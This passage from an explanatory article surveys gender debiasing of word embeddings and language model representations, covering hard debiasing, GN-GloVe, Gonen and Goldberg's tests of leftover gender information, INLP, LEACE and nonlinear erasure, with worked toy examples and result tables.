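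The algebra also allows removing more than one direction, and Bolukbasi and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Ben Schmidt to remove one for every gendered pair. A single direction may fit some embeddings worse than others. In the embeddings that Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained, the first component accounted for just over 40% of the variation, and the first two together accounted for more than 70%. On Wikipedia, the effect size for mathematics and arts fell from 1.64 to 1.28 with one direction removed and to 1.05 with two. On a collection of news text, removing the second direction barely changed the result of the same test.

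Researchers now apply the same method to language models. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) averaged the internal representations of 18 gendered words over thousands of Wikipedia sentences in four models. The first principal component explained between 32% and 42% of the variation. They then predicted the usual gender of 470 first names, using either a name's full representation or only its projection on that component. For Llama 3.1, accuracy was about 75% both ways. For Mistral, it fell from 74% to 68% with the projection alone, and two components seemed to describe gender better. One direction can therefore be enough to detect gender, but removing it may not be enough to debias a model, because any gender information outside that direction will remain.

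Methods still differ in how many directions they use. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) steers language models with only the first component, computed from phrases such as "He is" and "She is". *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes four directions from the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words.

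### What the 2016 tests found

After hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their test of 150 "she" and "he" analogies. Crowdworkers judged 6% of the pairs to be stereotyped, down from 19%. The number of appropriate pairs, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same. For "he is to doctor as she is to X", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician".

The fall in stereotyped pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. The program looks for pairs that differ in the same direction as "she" and "he", which is exactly g after equalising. Neutralised words have no component along g, so the program always gives a pair of them a score of zero. "Nurse" and "surgeon" therefore can't reappear, however strongly other parts of their vectors still reflect gender. All nine remaining stereotyped pairs, such as "hostess" with "bartender" and "maid" with "housekeeper", contain a word from the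 list of 218 exemptions.

Debiasing hardly changed the embedding's scores on tests of general quality. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 on one benchmark and from 54.5 to 54.1 on another, and accuracy on standard analogies stayed at 57.0. But these benchmarks mostly test words that have little to do with gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used 506 analogies that debiasing should preserve, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". Even the best version of hard debiasing raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1% on news text and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia. They concluded that the method removes too much gender information. This may be partly because the method also neutralises any gendered word that the classifier leaves off its word list.

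Bolukbasi and colleagues had no correct answers to check indirect bias against, so they looked at examples. Before debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football". After debiasing, both had moved down, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" were near the top. "Bookkeeper" only fell from second place to fourth, though it is hard to see what in the job would link it to softball.

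### Training gender into one coordinate

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) argues that hard debiasing carries errors in the word list over into the result and deletes gender information that some users need, for example in medicine and social science. Its alternative, GN-GloVe, trains a new embedding that stores gender in one reserved coordinate, which users can keep or drop.

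GN-GloVe adds two terms to the quantity that GloVe minimises during training. Let z be a word's reserved coordinate and u the rest of its vector. The training program minimises

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual objective, which makes the dot products of word vectors match the logarithms of how often the words occur together. J_D pushes the z values of male and female words apart:

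J_D = −|Σ z (male words) − Σ z (female words)|

J_E discourages neutral words from carrying gender in their other coordinates:

J_E = Σ (v · u)² over the neutral words

v is the average difference, in those other coordinates, between the male and female words in a pair. The program re-estimates it at the start of each pass through the data. Dictionary definitions determine which words count as male, female or neutral, so this method also needs a word list, though not a separate classifier.

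Zhao and colleagues trained all their embeddings on Wikipedia and compared GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe and with hard-debiased GloVe.

| Test | GloVe | Hard-debiased | GN-GloVe | GN-GloVe without z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of occupations' projection on he–she | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 | |
| Definitional pair chosen, all 440 questions | 80.2% | 84.1% | 97.7% | |
| Definitional pair chosen, 40 questions with unseen pairs | 57.5% | 25% | 75% | |
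| Pronoun gap (points) | 30.2 | 15.7 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

The questions in the two middle rows ask which of four word pairs is most like "he" and "she". One pair differs by definition ("waiter" and "waitress"), one by stereotype ("doctor" and "nurse"), and the other two have nothing to do with gender. GN-GloVe nearly always ranked the definitional pair first, but its training used 20 of the 22 definitional pairs. The 40 questions built on the two definitional pairs left out of training are a fairer test. GN-GloVe still did best on those questions, while hard debiasing did worse than no debiasing. These percentages are rough because they rest on only two word pairs.

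The last row comes from a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" refers to the CEO, which fits the stereotype. The gap is the difference between the program's score on such sentences and its score on the same sentences with the opposite pronoun. Hard debiasing roughly halved the gap, and GN-GloVe did about as well only when Zhao and colleagues dropped z. GN-GloVe's advantage is therefore that it preserves definitional gender and lets users decide whether to keep it. However, it requires a full training run, which *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020) describes as difficult and expensive for a large body of text.

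### Whether the bias lies along the direction

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe both assume that the gender bias in a neutral word is the component of its vector along the gender direction. Hard debiasing deletes that component, and GN-GloVe penalises it in every coordinate but one. The toy embedding shows how the assumption can fail. Neutralising lowers the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" only from 0.87 to 0.80, so by Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure of indirect bias, gender would account for just 8% of the similarity. Most of the similarity comes from the second coordinate, which also reflects gender in the text but is at right angles to g.

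Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out when removing the pairs' differences does make vectors unbiased. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table M that records how strongly each word goes with every other word. In their definition, a word w is unbiased with respect to a pair x and y if M has the same entry for w with x as for w with y. If the compression loses nothing, and under a further assumption about the geometry of the vectors, the two entries differ by

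M(w, x) − M(w, y) = λ w · (x − y)

where λ is a constant of the embedding, unrelated to the parameter in soft debiasing. Making w perpendicular to x − y therefore has the same effect as training on text in which w favours neither word.

This guarantee is stronger than the one Bolukbasi and colleagues offered, but it doesn't cover their procedure. It requires removing every direction that the pairs' differences span, which can mean ten directions for ten pairs, and leaving the vectors at their original lengths. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed one principal component and set all lengths to 1. Even when both conditions are met, the guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs. A word that is unbiased between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", because the two pairs' differences need not be parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that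 this may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing.

Other researchers asked whether the problem was the use of a straight line. Hall Maudslay and colleagues thought it increasingly evident that gender bias "is not linear in embedding space". Vargas and Cotterell tested this with kernel methods, which compare vectors as if a curved transformation had first moved them into a larger space. Removing a flat subspace there is equivalent to removing a curved one from the original embedding. The curved versions did no better overall. In the Google News embedding, for example, linear removal left a career and family effect size of 1.33, and the three main curved versions left between 1.31 and 1.32.

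Vargas and Cotterell take this as support for the idea that gender bias forms a linear subspace, though they add that some other non-linear technique might work better. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes that researchers had already questioned the effectiveness of the method Vargas and Cotterell extended. Their own results also show that removing the subspace left some gender information behind. They trained a classifier to tell whether words had originally leaned strongly male or female, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. After linear removal, its accuracy fell from about 97% to 70% on the Google News vectors and from 98% to 76% on GloVe.

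Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later helped develop a program that searches embeddings for biases without a preset list of groups to examine. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program found offensive associations even in a supposedly debiased embedding.

More recent work suggests that language models can encode stereotypes linearly but partly outside the gender direction. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear classifiers on six models' representations of sentences that mention a man or a woman, then applied the classifiers to 160 occupation sentences that mention neither. The classifiers separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with scores between 0.69 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers trained on the occupation sentences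 themselves scored 1.00 in every model. With only 16 occupations, these classifiers may just have learned to recognise the job titles, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts the argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions rather than just one. This argument led researchers to repeat the projection many times.

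## Testing what hard debiasing leaves behind

Hard debiasing sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero, so measuring that component again only checks the arithmetic. Gonen and Goldberg instead examined the rest of the vector in the hard-debiased Google News embedding and in GN-GloVe. In most cases, they could still tell which words had leaned male and which female before debiasing. In their view, both methods were mostly "hiding the bias, not removing it". Their tests require only the vectors from before and after debiasing and a few word lists, so others can run them on any debiased embedding whose original is available.

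### Recovering a word's old gender

Gonen and Goldberg started from the 50,000 most frequent entries and dropped very long ones and those with capitals, digits or punctuation. They also removed the words that each method treats as gendered, such as "mother" and "queen". This left 26,189 words for the hard-debiased embedding and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They labeled each word by projecting its vector in the untreated embedding onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". GN-GloVe has no earlier version, so for its baseline they used ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

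The clustering test used the 500 words that had leaned most strongly toward "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most strongly toward "she". The k-means algorithm sorted the 1,000 debiased vectors into two groups without using the gender labels. K-means places two centre points among the vectors, assigns each word to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the groups stop changing. After hard debiasing, the groups matched the old labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. Random grouping would match about 50%.

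In another test, Gonen and Goldberg found each word's nearest neighbours and calculated the percentage that had leaned male in the untreated embedding. They then correlated this percentage with the word's own original projection. If debiasing had scattered the stereotyped words, the correlation would have fallen toward zero. They also ran the test separately on the professions listed in the 2016 paper.

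The last of these tests trains a classifier to predict whether a word originally leaned male or female. It uses the 5,000 words with the strongest original lean, half of them male and half female. The classifier trains on 1,000 of these words with their labels, then predicts the labels of the other 4,000. It is a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, so it could also use patterns that a linear classifier would miss.

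| Test | Google News, original | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy, 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Hard debiasing had some effect. The classifier's errors rose from 70 words to 445, and the original projection accounted for 37% of the variation in professions' neighbours (the square of the correlation), down from 56%. But all the scores stayed far above chance.

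The tests also give conflicting results about which method worked better. GN-GloVe has the lower clustering score, but the classifier recovers gender from it more accurately. This is possible because k-means splits the vectors along their most prominent division, which may not be gender, while a classifier trained on labelled examples can detect a fainter one. A low clustering score is therefore weak evidence that the gender information is gone.

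Finally, Gonen and Goldberg repeated the three gender tests from the original WEAT study. Two of the tests had used words such as "girl" and "brother", which debiasing handles well, so Gonen and Goldberg replaced these words with the men's and women's first names from the career and family test. For the hard-debiased embedding, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. There are 12,870 possible splits of the words, so a p-value of 0.000077, or about 1 in 12,870, means that no other split separated them as well as the stereotyped one.

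All six results are below the usual threshold of 0.05, although 0.0467 would not be significant after correcting for three tests. The p-values don't show how much the associations weakened, and Gonen and Goldberg give no effect sizes.

### Why one projection changes so little

Gonen and Goldberg explain these results by pointing out that most pairs of words keep their previous similarity "almost by definition". The effect is easy to calculate. Let p and q be the gender components of two neutral words w and v, whose vectors have length 1. After neutralising, their similarity is

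(w · v − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

For occupations in the Google News embedding, the average size of the gender component was 0.08. If two occupations both lean female by 0.08 and have a similarity of 0.5, debiasing lowers their similarity to 0.497. If one leans female and the other male, it rises to 0.510. Even with components of 0.3, which is high for this embedding, the similarity of two words that lean the same way only drops to 0.45, so words that were neighbours before debiasing mostly remain neighbours.

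The toy embedding has much larger gender components, and its words stay grouped after neutralising. The sign of the second coordinate still separates the four job words perfectly by their original gender association, so k-means would find the same two groups even though DirectBias and the WEAT statistic are both zero.

The name tests work for a similar reason. A neutralised word such as "algebra" has no component along the gender direction, so any association it still has with "Amy" or "John" must come from other directions.

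### The 2016 measure of indirect bias

The measure of indirect bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, called β (beta), estimates how much of two words' similarity comes from gender. Let w⊥ be the part of w that remains after subtracting its projection on the gender direction, and define v⊥ in the same way. Then

β(w, v) = (w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)) / (w · v)

The fraction inside the brackets is the two words' similarity after neutralising, so β is the share of the original similarity that neutralising removes. β is 0 if neither word has a gender component.

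Bolukbasi and colleagues found that β with "softball" was 67% for "receptionist", 38% for "homemaker" and 35% for "waitress". On the male side, β with "football" was 42% for "maestro" and 31% for "businessman", but only 2% for "footballer", which has an obvious connection to "football" other than gender.

β can be large even when debiasing changes little. If two words have a similarity of 0.1 and both have gender components of 0.25, neutralising them lowers their similarity to 0.04. This is a drop of only 0.06, but β is 60%. An embedding can therefore have percentages like the one for "receptionist" and "softball" even if its overall layout hardly changes.

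The more serious problem is that β measures only the gender that lies along the gender direction. In the toy embedding, β for "nurse" and "receptionist" is (0.872 − 0.8) / 0.872, or about 8%, because it excludes any gender information in the second coordinate. Something similar may explain why β is only 20% for "bookkeeper" and "softball", which have no obvious connection apart from gender.

β also can't show whether hard debiasing worked. Neutralised words have no gender component, so β is automatically 0 for every pair of them, including "nurse" and "receptionist" at a similarity of 0.8. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge that the 2016 paper mentioned indirect bias, but object that it didn't measure how widespread the problem was before and after debiasing. Their own tests can do this because they take the labels from the untreated vectors.

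### Other languages, groups and methods

Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, repeated the clustering test on six Dutch embeddings. They used the words for "man" and "woman" because "zij", the Dutch word for "she", also means "they". In five of the embeddings, k-means recovered the old labels with at least 99.5% accuracy both before and after hard debiasing.

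The sixth embedding, FastText, scored only 61.1% before treatment and 60.5% after, a difference of six words in 1,000. Yet the untreated FastText vectors had significant WEAT effect sizes between 1.15 and 1.53 on all three gender tests. An embedding can evidently be strongly stereotyped and still score low on the clustering test, probably because the most prominent division among its vectors is not gender.

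The Dutch WEAT results are also consistent with the English ones. In one of the embeddings, hard debiasing cut the effect size from 1.76 to 0.95 on the mathematics and arts test, which used gendered words, but only from 1.87 to 1.84 on the career and family test, which used first names. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis suggest that names may encode gender in different directions from words like "grandma".

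In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended hard debiasing beyond gender to race and religion, using an embedding trained on Reddit posts by American users. For religion, they counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours leaned toward a given group, and correlated this count with the profession's own original lean. They then removed one to three dimensions.

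| Group | Original correlation | One dimension removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| Christian | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| Muslim | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.712 |

The correlations remained high, and removing one dimension raised the correlation for the Jewish group. Manzini and colleagues conclude that removing the bias component isn't enough for groups other than men and women either. But they report these correlations only for religion, so their paper is weaker evidence about race.

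Repeating the projection removes more gender information. When *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (2019) applied a method of this kind to the Google News embedding, clustering accuracy was 95.9% after two projections, 87.4% after four and 74.3% after six, and it was still falling. This supports the idea that gender information is spread over many directions.

Gonen and Goldberg also expected similar results for adversarial debiasing, which trains the embedding against a second program built to detect gender, but they didn't test it. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (2021) did, and its results suggest that the method removes bias more effectively than they expected. The paper presents this as a reason for further study, so it is still unclear whether Gonen and Goldberg's findings hold for every method that starts from the same definition of bias.

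### Whether gender is still recoverable

One can conclude from these experiments that gender information is still recoverable, or make the stronger claim that this information consists of stereotypes, or the still stronger claim that it will cause harm. The evidence is strongest for the first conclusion.

K-means doesn't use the labels, and the classifier has to predict labels it hasn't been given, so taking the labels from the original vectors doesn't make the tests circular. Both could succeed only because the rest of the vector carries information about the component that debiasing deleted. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the tests on embeddings of news text and Wikipedia, with a gender direction built from a separate set of 23 word pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored how closely the clusters matched the labels. Hard debiasing with two directions removed and thousands of names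 added to the list of pairs lowered this score by 11% on news text and by 1% on Wikipedia.

The results depend on the choice of words. The clustering test covers only the most extreme 1,000 of 26,189 words, less than 4% of the vocabulary, and a typical word would be much harder to assign to a cluster. The test also lacks a control. One could delete a direction without social significance, such as the difference between "summer" and "winter", and see whether the words at its two ends still form separate clusters. If they do, the clustering result reflects how embeddings store information in general. Gender would still be recoverable, but the result would be less surprising.

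### Whether the remaining information is stereotype

Words may also stay clustered for reasons other than gender. The 500 most female words in the Google News embedding include "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the 500 most male ones include "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery". Many of the male words come from sports reporting and would belong together even if women's sport dominated the news. Bolukbasi and colleagues had the stated aim of preserving links among words about fashion and among words about football. An embedding that achieved this aim might still fail the clustering test.

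Hall Maudslay and colleagues also argue that debiasing shouldn't aim to remove every indirect association. Their example is "engineer" and "car". Both words are stereotypically associated with men, but engineers have plenty to do with cars, so debiasing shouldn't necessarily weaken the link between the two words.

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) responds to the 2019 paper with two possible explanations for the clusters. The debiasing may have been incomplete, perhaps because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues showed, removing bias with respect to some word pairs doesn't guarantee removing it with respect to others. Or the clusters may reflect something that merely coincides with gender stereotypes, such as types of occupation. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the results are not evidence against bias measures that use cosine similarity.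 They may be right, but this does little to defend hard debiasing, because under the first explanation, bias remains.

Choosing the wrong test words makes it even harder to separate gender from topic. In *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) turned the clustering and classifier tests into standard checks, using word lists fixed in advance instead of labels from the original vectors. But one of their tests checks whether science words such as "physics" and "chemistry" still separate from arts words such as "poetry" and "dance". Any useful embedding should separate them, whether or not it associates science with men.

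Clustering tests are also harder to interpret in languages with grammatical gender, because they could recover gender from grammar alone. In Spanish and French, every noun is masculine or feminine, and the articles and adjectives around it usually agree with it. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) predicted a noun's grammatical gender from its vector with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that grammar has a larger effect than stereotyped topics. Anyone running a clustering test in these languages would first have to separate the effect of grammar from that of stereotypes.

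A better test would use words that have little reason to be associated except through gender. In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell (2023) object that nobody knows how scattered stereotyped words should be, since a word's ordinary meaning may partly predict its stereotype. They therefore return to WEAT but replace the explicitly gendered words with adjectives that people associate with men, such as "handsome" and "tough", or with women, such as "sentimental" and "fussy".

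Their example is "handsome" and "engineer". Suppose that in a text, each male engineer is three times as likely as each female one to be called handsome, and two-thirds of the engineers are men. If half the engineers were women and nothing else changed, engineers would be called handsome 6/7 as often. The imbalance therefore strengthens the link between the two words, even though neither is gendered by definition. Swapping pronouns doesn't fully correct this, because the link can also appear in sentences that never mention the engineer's gender.

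In ordinary GloVe vectors, the adjectives were strongly associated with stereotypically male and female professions (median effect size 1.14 over ten training runs) and with mathematics and arts (1.31). George and colleagues didn't test hard debiasing, but they tested a method that swaps gendered words in the training text. It reversed the direct association of mathematics and arts with gendered words, from 0.90 to −0.73, but left the indirect association at 1.38.

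This is better evidence of surviving stereotypes than a cluster of sports terms, but it isn't perfect. The list of feminine adjectives includes "sympathetic" and the list of feminine professions includes "therapist", and people expect therapists to be sympathetic whatever their gender.

First names provide some evidence that clusters can outlast stereotypes. Swinger and colleagues found that names in a debiased embedding still grouped by gender, but the most strongly gendered groups had far fewer statistically significant associations with other words. Names carry gender by convention, so debiasing can succeed even if they stay grouped. It should move women's names away from words like "homemaker", and it had some success at this. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that some of the surviving information is stereotype, but the 92.5% figure doesn't measure how much.

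### Whether it causes harm

Gonen and Goldberg argue that links among neutral words are more dangerous than sexist analogies, which they call "party tricks". Their classifier test shows that the résumé-sorting program in their example could detect gender from debiased vectors, but they didn't build such a program or measure any decisions about people. The vectors alone aren't enough to infer harm, because *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that intrinsic measures of bias poorly predict bias in applications.

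Some evidence suggests that calling the debiasing superficial goes too far. In Zhao and colleagues' pronoun test, GN-GloVe narrowed the program's performance gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences by about a third, and by almost half when its reserved coordinate was dropped. Removing gender from one direction changed how the program treated pronouns, even though k-means could still recover the original gender association of 85.6% of the most biased words in GN-GloVe.

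Breaking up the clusters may not add much. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) proposed methods that did significantly better on the clustering tests than earlier ones. They also did best on a pronoun test, but the debiasing methods differed little from each other there compared with how much they all differed from the original embedding. A program using vectors from one of the new methods was also much less accurate on a dataset of film reviews, at 68.5% compared with 80.9% for ordinary GloVe.

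## Removing all linearly readable gender information

After Gonen and Goldberg showed how much gender information a single projection leaves behind, other researchers tried more thorough projections to achieve linear erasure, which means changing the vectors so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute from them. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can only divide the space with a flat boundary.

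### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses classifiers to find the directions to remove. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier's weights give a direction, and INLP subtracts each vector's projection on it. Hard debiasing uses the same subtraction, but takes the direction from pairs such as "she" and "he" instead of learning it from labelled examples. After the subtraction, the old classifier predicts the same gender for every word. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors may still find gender along another direction, so INLP removes that direction too, and repeats the process until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

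Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors. Their examples were the 7,500 words that leaned most toward "he", the 7,500 that leaned most toward "she", and 7,500 neutral words. They set aside 30% of the words for testing.

| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy of a small neural network | | 85.0% |
| Overlap between clusters and gender labels | 100% | 0.31% |
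| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

A linear classifier's accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, which learns from data which directions to remove. It was still 80.7% when Ravfogel and colleagues instead removed ten directions taken from the word pairs in the 2016 paper.

INLP removed the clusters that survived hard debiasing, as expected, since it trains on the same kind of label that the clustering test uses. The three association tests with first names are more independent, and none showed a significant association after INLP (p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). The neighbour test was much less favourable, because professions that had leaned male still had mostly male-leaning neighbours. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may still count as male on this test just because it lies near other scientific jobs that originally leaned male.

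### The cost in meaning

In the toy embedding, a linear classifier can still separate the four job words by their second coordinate after neutralising. INLP therefore removes that coordinate in a second round, which also destroys any other information it held.

| Word | After neutralising | After a second round |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| receptionist | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0.6) |
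| engineer | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| captain | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0.6) |

No classifier can now recover the stereotype. But "nurse" and "engineer" are now both zero vectors, and "receptionist" and "captain" have identical vectors. The second coordinate represented contexts associated with gender in text, such as hospitals and machinery, and those contexts also accounted for most of the differences between the jobs. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes the general problem that every projection shortens the vectors, and enough projections would reduce them to zero.

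A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions and loses far less. Ravfogel and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after INLP and found little damage. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose on four benchmarks, including one where it went from 0.373 to 0.489. They call this surprising, since a projection can only discard information. They tentatively suggest that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity.

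Removal did more damage to first names. The nearest neighbours of "Robert" were "Richard", "William" and "James" before removal, and the nearest afterwards was "Pattinson", as in the actor Robert Pattinson. For "Sophia", they were "Anna", "Lydia" and "Julia" before, and the nearest afterwards was "Hagia", as in Hagia Sophia, the building in Istanbul. The vectors had lost much of the information that these words are men's and women's names, which is a fact about English rather than a stereotype. Similarity benchmarks would not detect this loss unless they included names.

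Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaced INLP's 35 rounds with one projection along the difference between the average male-leaning and average female-leaning vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well, and random words kept more of their old neighbours. INLP did better on WEAT, but most of its additional effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

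### Cleaning up the gender direction first

Another possibility is that hard debiasing removes too little because it starts from a distorted gender direction. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) attribute this distortion in *Double-Hard Debias* to word frequency, which strongly affects where words lie in an embedding. When they retrained GloVe on text with extra copies of sentences containing "boy", the length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman".

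Double-Hard Debias takes the main directions of variation among the most gendered words and tries removing each one before hard debiasing. It selects the direction whose removal gives the lowest clustering accuracy. For GloVe, this was the second principal component.

| Test | GloVe | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, top 1,000 words | 100% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
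| Career and family effect size | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Pronoun gap, harder sentences (points) | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |

The clustering result is weak evidence because the method uses clustering accuracy to choose what to remove. The association of first names with career and family hardly changed. The pronoun result is stronger evidence because it comes from a separate task. It shows that a method can make a program fairer in use while leaving a strong WEAT association in place.

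### The smallest change that is enough

INLP stops when its classifiers can no longer predict gender, but it doesn't guarantee that it has removed as little as possible. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average vector. For gender, the average of the female examples must equal the average of the male ones.

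One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If the groups have the same average vector, they therefore get the same average output. Training uses a convex loss, so the average loss over a group's outputs is at least the loss at their average. Replacing every output with the shared average therefore can't increase the loss.

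Many transformations make the averages equal, and the method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. Let x be a word's vector, d the difference between the two group averages, μ the average of all the vectors, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For two groups, and assuming that Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

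x′ = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)] d

The expression in brackets determines how much of d to subtract from each vector. An ordinary projection would use only the component of x along d. LEACE also accounts for how the coordinates are correlated, so it changes the rest of the vector less.

In the toy embedding, the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.72, 0.24) and the average of "engineer" and "captain" is (−0.6, −0.72, 0.24), so d is (1.2, 1.44, 0). The number in brackets is 0.5 for "nurse" and "receptionist" and −0.5 for "engineer" and "captain".

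| Word | Original vector | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.08, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.08, 0.48) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0, −0.08, 0) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.08, 0.48) |

Both groups now average (0, 0, 0.24). Unlike two rounds of INLP, LEACE keeps all four words distinct. But "nurse" and "engineer" are only 0.16 apart, down from 2, so even the smallest change that removes all linearly readable gender information removes most of the difference between them.

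Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their short online biographies. They measured bias as the gap between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier got right, combined over all professions. LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the representations with gender erased, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Anyone who trains a new classifier after erasing gender, as most users of a shared embedding would, should expect the smaller reduction in bias.

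### Gender within a profession

Equal averages over a whole dataset don't imply equal averages within each profession, which may explain why the gap came back. Suppose that 80% of the women in a set of biographies are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and that the men are the reverse. If some direction scores every nurse 1 and every surgeon 0, women average 0.8 and men 0.2, so the direction reveals gender. To make the averages equal while still telling nurses from surgeons, an eraser must give women lower scores than men in the same profession, which makes gender readable within each profession.

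He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute are statistically associated, linear erasure over the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable within task groups. Their experiments used face photographs and chest X-rays, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data.

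A variant of INLP addresses this problem by training each round's classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to reduce the gap on BERT's representations from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They trained 300 classifiers to do this, whereas LEACE removes one direction.

He and colleagues also warn against the common practice of checking LEACE with a linear classifier fitted to the same data. That classifier will perform at chance by construction, so its failure doesn't show whether gender is still linearly readable in new data. The check needs examples that LEACE was not fitted to, and it should test within professions as well as across them.

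### Nonlinear classifiers

In the toy example, a nonlinear classifier can still recover the original grouping perfectly after LEACE by combining the second and third coordinates. A word is female-leaning if its second coordinate is positive and its third is zero, or if its second is negative and its third is positive. Even a linear classifier can get three of the four words right, because LEACE's guarantee applies to the average loss, not the number of correct answers.

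This gap occurs in practice. After INLP, the small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. The kind of curved-boundary classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used scored no better than chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear classifier's failure is poor evidence that gender information is gone.

Researchers have since built nonlinear erasers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) almost fully removed gender from GloVe vectors, but gender became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to compress each vector and a second to reconstruct the original from the compressed version plus a gender label. Since the label supplies gender, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any statistical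 link between the compressed version and the label. If the reconstruction is perfect and no link remains, the compressed version contains everything in the original except gender.

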